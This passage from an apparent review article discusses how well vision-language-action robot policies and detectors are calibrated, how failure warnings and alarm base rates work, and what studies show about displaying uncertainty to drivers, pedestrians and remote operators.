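Even successful recalibration corrects only a detector's confidence scores, not its detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores on foggy street scenes with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the frequency of correct detections at that level and never lets a higher score map to a lower frequency. Calibration improved, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately in fog. In the other, Oksuz and colleagues trained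 a detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another, where it erred mostly by missing objects, which recalibration cannot fix because missed objects have no score.

### The confidence of robot policies

Zollo and Zemel carried out the first study of calibration in vision-language-action models. They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". They used four suites of ten tasks each. One suite varies the positions of objects, one varies the objects themselves, one varies the goal, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks such as putting two items in a basket. They also ran two compressed versions of OpenVLA on the first three suites, which made 22 combinations of model and suite. They ran each combination 500 times, with 50 different starting arrangements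 per task.

The confidence was the average probability of the chosen action tokens, taken before the robot moved. The table gives the ECE for the uncompressed models, with the success rate in brackets:

| Model | Positions | Objects | Goals | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.088 (83%) | 0.060 (88%) | 0.151 (76%) | 0.381 (53%) |
| MolmoAct | 0.113 (86%) | 0.046 (94%) | 0.129 (85%) | 0.175 (77%) |
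| UniVLA | 0.162 (97%) | 0.082 (96%) | 0.116 (96%) | 0.134 (93%) |
| NORA | 0.099 (89%) | 0.210 (96%) | 0.065 (88%) | 0.184 (67%) |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each ECE is computed from 12 bins of about 42 trials each, and a success rate of 85% measured on 42 trials has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of the longer tasks, with an ECE of 0.381. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91%. Its Brier score was 0.398 (lower is better), while a display that always showed 53% would have scored 0.249. NORA was mostly underconfident in the suite that varies the objects. It succeeded 96% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 4 points of its 21-point calibration error. An operator relying on NORA's score would keep interrupting a robot that was doing well.

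OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the models differ because they use different kinds of tokens. Each token in OpenVLA and MolmoAct represents one dimension of the movement, whereas UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes that mix the dimensions, so the probability of a code may be less related to success.

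How token probabilities are combined also matters, and no rule suits every model. Using the lowest probability instead of the average nearly doubled the expected calibration error (ECE) overall, from 0.137 to 0.270, but reduced it for MolmoAct, from 0.116 to 0.083.

Two simple corrections helped. The first uses 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The model computes a confidence for each, and the display shows the average. The robot carries out only the action for the original wording. For the full OpenVLA model, this reduced the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 with varied positions, from 0.060 to 0.036 with varied objects and from 0.151 to 0.116 with varied goals. It barely helped UniVLA and made MolmoAct's calibration very slightly worse. OpenVLA's Brier scores improved by only about 3 to 4%, much less than its ECE, so averaging mostly corrected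 the general level of confidence and did little to identify which episodes would fail.

The second correction treats each dimension of the movement separately. The ECE of one dimension could be twice that of another, and the dimension with the highest ECE varied between settings. Platt scaling, a standard method, adjusts the confidence using an S-shaped curve whose slope and position engineers fit to past successes and failures. Zollo and Zemel fitted one curve per dimension and averaged the results. They fitted the curves on a fifth of the trials, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Separate curves consistently performed better than a single one and lowered the ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

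All these results come from simulated tasks on which the models had received extra training. A hospital corridor at night is a harder test, so an operator there would probably face larger errors than those in the table.

### Why confidence can be high after a failure

An operator sees the confidence displayed when she takes over, which is rarely the confidence from before the first movement. It therefore matters how calibration changes during a task.

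Zollo and Zemel measured calibration at 100 points across each episode for OpenVLA and one compressed version of it on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse, in some cases almost returning to its starting level. The gap between average confidence in successful and failed episodes was also widest around the middle and closed near the end. The pattern was similar for UniVLA.

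The score declines late because action-token probabilities concern the next movement, which can be obvious even when the task has already failed. If the hospital robot's gripper closes just short of the box of supplies, the policy may still assign high probability to lifting the arm, turning and driving to the ward. The displayed confidence might be 95%, while an accurate estimate of the chance of success would be close to zero.

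An operator who arrives after a failure may therefore see high confidence and could easily conclude that the policy is fine and the fault lies elsewhere. A low score can mislead her too. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot trained by people who opened and closed the empty gripper at random while moving it. The policy will be very unsure whether to open or close the gripper during those movements, although either choice makes no difference to the task.

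Zollo and Zemel found that averaging all the confidences since the start of an episode separated failures from successes better than using the current value alone. However, the average was worse calibrated. Near the end, even the episodes with the lowest averages had high ones, although almost none of those episodes succeeded. An operator could therefore use the average to compare episodes, but not as a probability of success.

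They also illustrated how a robot might use the score in the middle of a task, when it is most reliable. The arm had to put a wine bottle on a rack. The proposed rule would stop the arm if it was touching or within a few inches of an object and its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one episode, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, so the rule could have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded. The stages came from the recorded length of each episode, which a working robot doesn't know in advance.

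### Estimating success instead of the next movement

A more direct remedy is to train a separate estimator to predict the outcome of the whole task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score to such predictions by comparing the estimate at each moment with the final result. They prove that the estimate with the lowest expected score is the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, this probability is the policy's value function, which researchers have long experience in estimating.

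Such an estimator can be trained with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it, and only the last towards the actual result. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 as the gripper closes and 0.3 a moment later, when the box has slipped. Training lowers the 0.8, even if the robot recovered in that episode. The estimates therefore depend less on luck in individual runs than they would under the more obvious method of labelling every moment of an episode with its final outcome.

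In tests on LIBERO and on recordings from a real arm, estimators trained this way consistently had lower Brier scores than those trained on final outcomes alone. Even with only the sequence of action probabilities as input, they matched or beat SAFE, an earlier failure detector that uses the model's internal signals. The probabilities therefore contain useful information about failure, but a display that shows them raw makes poor use of it.

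VLAConf, the method with the best AUROC in the first table, uses the policy's internal signals, so it also works for flow-matching models, which have no token probabilities. It first measures how well successful demonstrations cover the current situation. Each moment of each demonstration is assigned a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the internal signals. If similar situations occurred n times, each with a different random list, the best prediction is the average of those lists, and the average squared value of its entries is about 1/n. A large output therefore indicates an unusual situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after one. Platt scaling then uses a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert the running score into a probability of success.

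Huang and colleagues tested whether this probability could decide when to call for help. In 300 simulated episodes, the policy alone succeeded 88.7% of the time. When the riskiest 10% of episodes each got one short intervention, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar number of interventions were made at random. With interventions in 30% of episodes, success was 92.0%, lower than with interventions in the riskiest 10%. The helper was another program, not a person, and the researchers chose the riskiest episodes after seeing complete recordings, which no operator could do.

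In 151 trials on a real arm, VLAConf had an average ECE of 0.104, but its Brier scores were no better on any task than those of a constant prediction equal to the task's success rate. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50 trials at placing a cup, 43 of 53 at putting a toy duck in a cooker and 24 of 48 at folding a towel. VLAConf's Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271, while the constant would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250 (lower is better). The comparison is a little unfair to VLAConf because nobody knows the success rates before the trials.

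VLAConf remained well calibrated in simulations with altered lighting, cameras, objects and layouts, where its ECE stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. But the researchers refitted the Platt scaling for each altered suite, using labelled successes and failures from that suite. The hospital will have no such examples the first time its corridor lights fail.

### Signals that warn of failure

A warning signal only has to rise before or during a failure and stay low otherwise, so it doesn't have to be a probability. Averaging the signal often hides such a rise. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the entropy of OpenVLA's action tokens over whole episodes to predict failure. On the longer LIBERO tasks, the AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

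Averaging entropy over a whole episode can hide a short period of high uncertainty. Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps, with an entropy of 1.5 for the 60 steps around a fumbled grasp and 0.5 for the rest. Its average is 0.7, so it looks less risky than a harmless episode with an entropy of 0.8 throughout. If the software instead averages over a sliding window of 60 steps and keeps the highest result, the fumbled episode scores 1.5 and the harmless one 0.8.

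This pooling raised the AUROC on the longer tasks to 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the arm's commands switched direction, a sign of shaking or hesitation, raised it to 0.738. Learned weights for each dimension of the movement raised it to 0.838, with the gripper and the vertical direction among the most important. Results were best with fairly long windows of about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. Taking the single highest value did worse than the plain average, because successful episodes also contain brief, harmless spikes. A designer who displays the peak uncertainty of the last few seconds should therefore smooth the signal first.

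Detectors trained on actual failures do better still, although some lose much of their advantage on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Token-based uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on OpenVLA's longer tasks, about what chance would give. On a real arm moving cubes, one version of the SAFE detector scored 0.992 on tasks it was trained on and 0.797 on new ones.

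The performance of the detector that Park and colleagues propose fell less, from 0.966 to 0.914. They argue that a failed episode consists largely of normal behaviour, so labelling every moment of it as a failure trains a detector to treat normal behaviour as failure. They train theirs so that the highest score in a failed episode exceeds the highest in a successful one, and so that scores after the sharpest rise exceed those before it. They set the alarm threshold using recordings of successful runs. This method guarantees a chosen limit on false alarms only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. Their main results average over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%.

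*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how early a warning can come. Its VLA learned from more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts, and predicts the variance of its own movements. An alarm sounds when three increases in a row exceed a threshold, so it responds to a rapid rise in variance rather than a high level. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of successful episodes would trigger the alarm. Across seven tasks on real robots, the first alarm came on average 1.54 seconds before the failure began, with task averages from 1.39 to 1.85 seconds.

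That lead time is long enough for a robot to stop itself, but a remote operator would barely have time to look at the right screen. By comparison, the drivers Kunze and colleagues tested had seven seconds. The lead time also does not show how many failures set off an alarm. Lou and colleagues warn that the uncertainty signal is not a probability of failure.

LM-X also estimates how close the scene is to completion, which may suit a late-arriving operator better. In one sorting task, this estimate fell as soon as the robot abandoned a yellow object it had been reaching for, and recovered as the remaining objects went into place. Unlike confidence in the next movement, a progress estimate should stay low after the robot has dropped the box.

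### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 episodes and fails in 50. Its alarm catches 80% of the failures but also sounds in 10% of the successful episodes. These figures are invented, although the false-alarm rate matches the one set for LM-X.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Episode succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

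Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so the operator will find nothing wrong after about 70% of them, even though the detector works as specified. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because successes are so much more common than failures. If the robot failed half the time, as OpenVLA roughly does on the longer LIBERO tasks, 89% of alarms would be real. A detector whose alarms are mostly real on a difficult benchmark can therefore give mostly false alarms on a robot that rarely fails.

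After a handover, how much the alarm tells the operator depends on what caused the handover. If the alarm caused it, the 30% already includes that evidence, and seeing the same red light on the takeover screen adds none. If something else caused it, such as a nurse pressing the stop button, a fault was already much more likely. Suppose 60 of every 100 such handovers involve a real failure. With the same detection rates, the alarm will have sounded in 48 of these and in 4 of the other 40, so 92% of alarms are real. Silence is now far less reassuring, because 12 of the 48 silent handovers (25%) involve a real failure, compared with 10 of 865 silent episodes (about 1%) without a handover.

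Even these figures hold only if the alarm performs as well at handovers as in testing. It may not, particularly if it relies on action probabilities that recover after a failure.

An operator taking control already knows that the robot needs help. To work out which part failed, she needs to know how often each fault produces the signal on her screen. In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, 50 began in the object detector, 30 in the map position and 20 in the policy. High policy uncertainty appears in 80% of the policy faults, but also in half of the detector faults, because a strange input makes even a sound policy uncertain, and in 30% of the map faults. Of the 50 failures that show high policy uncertainty, the policy therefore caused 16, the detector 25 and the map position 9, so the detector is a better first guess than the policy. The calibration results above do not supply these rates,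 because they concern whether a task or a detection succeeds and not which component caused the failure.

### Do people notice?

An operator could in theory discover that a robot is overconfident by counting its successes and failures, but this would take a long time. If a robot always reports 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, there is still about a 15% chance that it will fail at most once in ten episodes, which would be consistent with its reported confidence. An operator who sees the robot only at handovers would find this even harder, because she sees its failures but not the successes she also needs to count.

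People react to errors they can check against the scene. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator as passengers of an automated vehicle. Each took three rides of about four minutes, during which the vehicle drove correctly and announced what it had detected and why it was acting. In one ride the announcements were too vague to reveal any mistake, with every car, van or bicycle described as a "vehicle". In the other two they were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong in one ride and 12 of 24 in the other. For example, the vehicle called a pedestrian a cyclist or reported that a green light was switched off.

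The passengers rated each ride on scales from 1 to 7 and could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Average per ride | Vague announcements | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher with many errors than with few. The wish to take over was significantly higher with many errors than with vague announcements, but the difference between many errors and few could have been due to chance. The passengers couldn't take over, so the study can't show whether they would have done so or whether doing so would have been a mistake.

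The experiment tested wrong labels rather than wrong percentages, which probably made the errors easier to notice. A passenger who can see that a pedestrian has been labelled a cyclist cannot see that a detection marked 90% should have been marked 70%. The vague announcements were more like wrong percentages because they concealed any mistakes, and passengers felt about as safe with them as they did when the vehicle was nearly always right.

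Noticing the errors also took attention. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to keep checking the vehicle's decisions because of the false announcements.

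## Which ways of displaying uncertainty have been tested?

What a display describes partly determines how much attention it takes and what a person can learn from it. Some displays show one overall level for the whole machine. Others show one value per function, such as steering or braking, or attach a value to an object or place, such as a detected trolley or a stretch of the planned route. The hospital operator could have a single light above her screen, three gauges, or a red outline around the trolley in the video.

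Any of these values can be shown as a number, word, icon, bar, colour, animation, shaded region in the scene or vibration. The feature that carries the value, such as colour or length, is called the encoding. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on expressive robot movement, adds the robot's behaviour, such as hesitating or retreating. A screen can show exact amounts, but people have to look at it and may have to interpret statistical terms.

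Many of the displays tested in cars show one overall level of uncertainty. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes several, including a confused face, seven bars that fill as confidence rises, and a heartbeat that speeds up as reliability falls.

Studies of these displays measure different things. They may test whether people agree on which version of a display means "more" (ordering), know what the display describes (comprehension), like it (preference), or drive or operate the robot better with it (performance). A display can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

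### Ordering colours, shapes and animations

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, compared eleven ways of showing uncertainty, using pictures of a road with graphics drawn over it. They wanted to show separate values for steering and speed control because earlier work suggested that people merge their trust in several aids, so a driver who distrusts one unreliable function may stop using the reliable ones too. They knew of no study that had tested whether separate values prevent this, and they did not test it themselves.

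The 46 participants sat at a monitor. One group judged graphics for steering and the other, graphics for speed control. For each encoding, participants ranked three pictures by urgency. For hue, the pictures were blue, purple and red.

A sorting score measured how many of the three pairs in each set were in the expected order. Blue, purple, red scored 1, while blue, red, purple scored 0.67 because one pair was reversed. Random sorting would average 0.5. The table gives the average for whichever direction most people favoured:

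| Encoding | Steering | Speed control |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Movement speed | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lightness | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Orientation | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Crispness of edges | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Grain of the texture | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Position | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Hue and saturation tied for steering, but the spread of the scores implies that three people swapped two neighbouring hues, while one person reversed the whole saturation scale. The reversal is worse, because that driver would relax when the display was most urgent. Reversal seems to have been more common with grain. For speed control, most people must have sorted the grain pictures consistently, about half of them in each direction, because the score of 0.52 was close to chance but the spread was too wide for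 random sorting.

Participants also rated each encoding's suitability from 0 to 100. Hue averaged 83 for steering and 79 for speed control, and no other encoding averaged above 69. People tended to prefer the encodings they sorted fastest. Familiarity may explain part of this, since people are used to colour as a sign of urgency.

The study therefore measured preference and how people ordered the colours by urgency, rather than by uncertainty. Participants in pilot tests had struggled with "system uncertainty" and "reliability", so the researchers used "urgency" as a more familiar word. The scores show that people agree on which colour means "pay attention now", but they don't establish that a driver would take red to mean uncertainty in the car's steering, or could tell from the colour how large that uncertainty is.

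In a car the substitution is reasonable, because rising uncertainty makes a takeover more likely. It works less well for the hospital robot. The robot may be very unsure whether a bag against the far wall contains laundry or rubbish, which is not urgent. It may also be almost certain that its arm is about to hit a drip stand, which is urgent.

The substitution may also have changed how people read the graphics. Participants ordered size, lightness, saturation and crispness in the opposite direction to what MacEachren and colleagues had found for uncertainty on maps. A blurred symbol on a map suits data that may be wrong, but participants viewing the driving scene ranked the sharp version as more urgent. An operator who sees a blurred box around a trolley could therefore conclude either that the detection is doubtful or that the trolley is nothing to worry about.

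Even the result for hue may depend on the particular colours. Hue did not do well in the map research, but that research used olive, green and purple, whose order is less familiar than that of blue, purple and red. Participants also saw all three levels side by side, while a driver sees one at a time and has to remember the others. Sunlight could make some of the graphics unusable.

### One level for the whole machine

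A driver or operator busy with something else may not look at a gauge. In *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays* (2018), Kunze, Marshall and colleagues tested whether people could read a light from the corner of their eye. They put a 50 cm strip of LEDs on top of the centre console in a driving simulator and asked 25 participants to keep their eyes on a tablet below it.

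The strip showed four levels of each of six encodings. After seeing the levels in order, participants saw them shuffled and rated from 0 to 10 how well the current light matched each of the four. They also rated how logical each encoding was for uncertainty and how much it would interrupt them, both on scales from 1 to 7:

| Encoding | Smallest lead of the correct level over the next best | Logical | Interrupting |
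|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the light | 3.15 | 3.52 | 2.84 |
| Hue, from blue to red | 0.60 | 5.32 | 2.24 |
| Pulse rate | 0.60 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| Size | 0.32 | 5.04 | 3.00 |
| Brightness | 0.04 | 4.32 | 2.92 |
| Movement speed | Two of the four levels misjudged | 5.04 | 3.52 |

On average, people matched all four levels correctly for every encoding except movement speed, though only barely for brightness. Position was the easiest to tell apart but the least logical. Hue was the most logical and the least interrupting, so it would suit a light that is on all day. Pulsing would suit the rare moment when the light has to interrupt. The experiment measured whether people could distinguish the levels and what they thought of the encodings, not whether they would take over better. The comparison also depends on the limits of the display, because the strip's length restricted size and position,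 and the risk of epileptic seizures restricted flashing to three times a second.

People may use fewer than four levels. In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) at the University of Duisburg-Essen and partner institutions showed 20 people a strip that changed colour every second on a continuous scale from red to green. Participants did sums and memorized letters on a tablet just below the strip while a simulated car overtook slower traffic. The car sometimes missed an oncoming vehicle or waited for one that did not exist, and participants could correct it with the pedals.

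In interviews afterwards, 70% of participants said the shades were hard to tell apart. They saw only red, yellow or green, which they took to mean "take over now", "something may go wrong" and "all good". The constant updates also confused them. One participant found it easier to look directly at the road, since reading the strip meant looking away from the task anyway.

The study measured comprehension and preference, and it can't show whether the strip led to better interventions. The colour was unrelated to the car's accuracy for long stretches, when accuracy stayed at 70% while the strip showed either 10–50% or 50–90%. Oddly, participants said they trusted the car more when the strip was reddish, possibly because the car did better than the red strip had led them to expect.

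Every participant wanted the car to communicate its reliability, but many said they were already overwhelmed with things to look at. Faltaous and colleagues recommend using a few distinct colours to show reliability continuously, and sound or vibration to request a takeover.

Sound and vibration may also work for conveying the confidence level itself. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2023) compared visual, auditory and vibrating displays of an automated car's confidence with no display. In virtual reality, 34 participants faced critical traffic situations while doing another task. Sound and vibration improved their experience, trust in the car and sense of safety. Participants also interacted less with the other task in critical situations when the car displayed its confidence.

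The last result is about behaviour and suggests that the displays drew people's attention to the road when it mattered. The other results are about preferences and attitudes, such as trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before.

### A vibration that points to an object

Krüger and colleagues used a belt with 16 vibrating motors to convey uncertainty about individual vehicles. When another vehicle was on course to hit the driver's car within nine seconds, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, and more strongly as the collision came closer. If the sensors could not tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth once a second across the directions of both lanes. The researchers rejected the simpler option of switching on several motors at once because people might feel this as a stronger vibration and think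 the collision was closer.

Fourteen people, 13 of them men, drove a simulated car at 120 km/h in fog that hid everything more than 33 m away, or about one second ahead. The study measured safety by the shortest time to collision, at current speeds, as drivers approached slower vehicles in their lane. This time averaged 3.92 seconds when the belt had exact lane information, 2.59 seconds with the sweeping signal, and 1.24 seconds when the belt gave no signal until the vehicle was within 33 m.

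Drivers also reported understanding the sweeping signal and rated their workload lower with it than with the late signal. They looked in their mirrors more when vehicles approached from behind. In rain, when they could see well for themselves, the sweeping signal made no significant difference to workload or gaze. The study measured comprehension, preference and performance, but it measured comprehension only by asking drivers whether they had understood.

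The improvement from 1.24 to 2.59 seconds is large, but probably not all of it came from showing uncertainty, because drivers with the sweeping signal also got their warning much earlier. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a belt that gave the early warning but pointed only to the most likely lane. The result supports passing on a vague detection without waiting for certainty more than it supports showing uncertainty. The participants drove throughout, so the experiment did not involve a handover.

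### A region that shows where the robot might go

In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) tested a worst-case region with 24 novice remote operators, who drove a simulated rover across moon-like ground with a 2.56-second delay between pressing a key and seeing the result. Each drove with delayed video alone and with three added displays. The network display showed each command moving along a timeline until it took effect. The path display drew the wheels' predicted tracks on the ground, assuming perfect conditions. The envelope display surrounded the predicted path with a translucent cone marking how far the rover could stray.

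To compute the cone, the software takes the largest effect that wheel slip, slopes, motor differences and other modelled disturbances could have on each wheel. The rover's forward speed is the average of its two wheel speeds, and its turning rate is the difference between those speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. Suppose both wheels should run at 0.20 m/s, are 0.30 m apart and can each be off by 5%. In the worst case, one runs at 0.19 m/s and the other at 0.21 m/s, so the rover turns at 0.067 radians per second. After 2.56 seconds, it has travelled about half a metre, points 10 degrees off course and is 4 cm to one side. Swapping the two errors gives the other edge of the cone.

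The envelope is therefore guaranteed to contain the rover if the model of the disturbances is right, but it does not show which positions inside it are more likely. A localization ellipse of two standard deviations looks similar, but it should miss the true position about 14% of the time. An operator who knows one of these displays could easily misread the other.

| | Video only | Network | Path | Envelope |
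|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish (limit 300 s) | 199 s | 204 s | 138 s | 185 s |
| Runs not finished, out of 24 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The envelope made the work feel easier than video alone, but it did not make people significantly faster. The path display also made the work feel easier than video alone, and people were significantly faster with it than with either video alone or the envelope. One participant used the cone to see whether the rover would hit a rock. Another found it so spread out that they mostly watched a single point in the middle.

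This is a poor result for the envelope, which was centred on the same predicted path, but the task gave it little chance to help. Cliffs and boundaries kept the rover from straying far, and the researchers measured speed, not accuracy or collisions. A worst-case region should matter more in a hospital corridor with people in it, where a small deviation could do serious harm. The displays also differed in more than uncertainty, because only the path display drew the wheel tracks as clear lines. An envelope with those lines inside it might have kept the speed advantage. This is one of the few studies to measure performance, workload and preference with people controlling a robot.

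### Colour along a predicted path

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) used colour and shape to show how an automated car's predictions become less certain further ahead (*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*). In an online study, 280 people each watched a two-minute video of a simulated ride. Most versions showed the predicted paths of the vehicles on the road as lines, double lines or widening cones. In some versions, the paths also changed from blue to red, faded out with distance, or did both.

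In this comparison, none of the twelve designs differed significantly from a video without paths in trust, workload, perceived safety or self-rated situation awareness, and the paper concludes that there was no clear best design. Fading paths were somewhat harder to understand. These results do not support the statement in the paper's abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next study partly because Kunze and colleagues had found that people order hues well, so their choice is not independent evidence for hue.

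The study measured self-reported understanding and attitudes. Participants did not have to act on a prediction, so the results don't show whether a coloured path would help an operator judge a robot's next movement.

### Percentages shown to pedestrians

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty on Display* that people may not know what a displayed percentage is a percentage of, even though percentages seem easy to put in order. In virtual reality, 26 participants crossed a street at night in front of an automated car, which always stopped for them. In two conditions, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20% below it. In the other two, the car showed no percentage and braked unevenly, more so when its confidence was supposed to be low.

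Participants saw the displays without any explanation. Afterwards, seven people said they thought the percentage meant confidence or certainty, six thought it meant the car's accuracy in detecting them, and four thought it was the car's battery level. Participants trusted the car more and felt safer when it showed percentages than when it braked unevenly, and when it conveyed high confidence rather than low. One said they would cross at 90% but wait at 20%, and some would not cross until the figure reached 100%.

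The study measured comprehension, trust and perceived safety, but not whether people crossed at the right moments. Every condition included some sign of uncertainty, so the study can't show whether a percentage raises trust compared with showing nothing. The car braked smoothly whenever it displayed a percentage, which could explain part of the percentage's advantage over uneven braking. The percentages were also invented, and if displaying 90% makes people trust a car more, it will do so whether or not the figure is accurate.

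A pedestrian has a few seconds, no training and one decision to make, while the hospital operator can learn what each figure means and look at other information. She is unlikely to mistake 62% beside a trolley for the battery level, but she could still mistake it for the chance that the trolley is in the right place on the map, or that the robot can get past it.

### Which display suits which estimate

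Detection confidence should be displayed on the object, so that the operator can see which detection is doubtful. Kunze and colleagues cite a military experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, in which people relied on an identification aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the target's identity. An outline in two or three colours would probably be enough, with the exact figure available on request. The designer must decide whether red means doubtful or dangerous, since the sorting study suggests that people will read it as urgent.

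Localization uncertainty is a distance, so a region drawn to scale on the map suits it best. The operator can then see whether the robot might be too close to a door frame. *SPIRIT* (2026), a system for controlling a robot arm remotely, reduces the uncertainty in an object's position and orientation to a single figure, the overall size of its covariance matrix. A single figure for the hospital robot would hide that its position is much less certain along the corridor than across it. The envelope results suggest that the region should also clearly mark the best estimate.

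Policy uncertainty is about what the robot will do next, so the operator needs to see the intended movement along with the confidence. *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022), a simulator study with 49 people, displayed a car's intended decision in a critical situation with a confidence value. The uncertainty was about what a pedestrian would do, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about the car's own action. A picture seems better than sound for showing the plan itself. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people who shared control with a robot found visual feedback more helpful than auditory feedback for understanding its plan. Sound or vibration is better suited to a simple alarm, which has no movement to show.

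| Estimate | Closest tested display | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Detection confidence | Hue for steering and speed control; a belt that shows the direction of a detected vehicle | Coloured outlines on a robot's video when some confident detections are wrong; shading where the detector may have missed something |
| Localization uncertainty | Worst-case envelope around a predicted path | An ellipse on the map during a handover; two separate regions when the robot could be at either of two doors |
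| Policy uncertainty | Colour along predicted paths; an intended decision with a confidence value | Several possible arm movements drawn together; different encodings for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty |

None of these studies showed all three estimates to an operator at once, as the hospital robot's screen would. If all three used hue, the operator could compare them quickly, but a red outline, a red region and a red path might be hard to tell apart in the same part of the picture. A different encoding for each would keep them distinct, but Kunze and colleagues note from vision research that people are worse at picking out a feature at a glance when several features vary at once, unless all of them carry the same information.

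## How well do people read uncertainty displays when time is short?

People can misread an uncertainty display even when they aren't rushed. They may put its colours in the right order and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) notes, citing earlier research, that even experts often misunderstand simple error bars. An operator who has to take control of a robot quickly can make the same mistakes, and she may also run out of time before she has read the display.

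### Common misreadings

The edge of a shaded uncertainty region looks like a hard limit. If the hospital robot's map shows a two-standard-deviation ellipse that ends five centimetres short of a drip stand, the operator may conclude that the robot can't be touching the stand. But the robot's true position falls outside such an ellipse about one time in seven, and in some of those cases the robot is closer to the stand than the ellipse's edge is.

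People may also look only at the middle of an uncertainty region and ignore its size. Hegarty and colleagues (2016), in *Where Are You?*, studied how non-experts read position uncertainty on maps like those in a satellite navigation app. With a single uncertain region, participants assumed they were at its centre. When they had to combine two uncertain estimates, they most often gave more weight to the more certain one, so they could use a region's size when the task required it.

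Another mistake is deterministic construal, or reading a range as a definite forecast. Suppose the screen gives the gripper's next height as 0.9–1.1 m because the policy will probably stop it somewhere in that range. An operator could easily think the gripper will start at 0.9 m and rise to 1.1 m, or that it will stop at exactly 1.0 m. If a shelf is at 1.05 m, either misreading may lead her to the wrong decision.

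People also misread the range for an average. In an experiment on treatment effects, people overestimated the benefit and offered to pay more for it when they saw the interval for the average effect instead of the wider interval for individual outcomes. If the hospital robot's trips take 10 minutes on average, give or take half a minute, a single trip may still take 6 minutes or 14. An operator who mistakes the range for the average for the range of single trips will tell the ward to expect its supplies too early.

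People also neglect base rates, or how common something is before any evidence comes in. Just as most alarms can be false on a robot that rarely fails, most reports of a person in a locked storeroom can be false even if the same detector is nearly always right on a busy ward, and the operator sees the same outline on the screen in both places.

Finally, people treat probabilities as yes-or-no answers. *Visualizing uncertainty*, a textbook chapter by Claus Wilke, gives the example of a party that leads an election forecast by one percentage point, with a margin of error of 1.76 points. Many people would take this to mean that the party will win. If the margin is a 95% interval and the errors are Gaussian, the other party still has about a 13% chance of winning.

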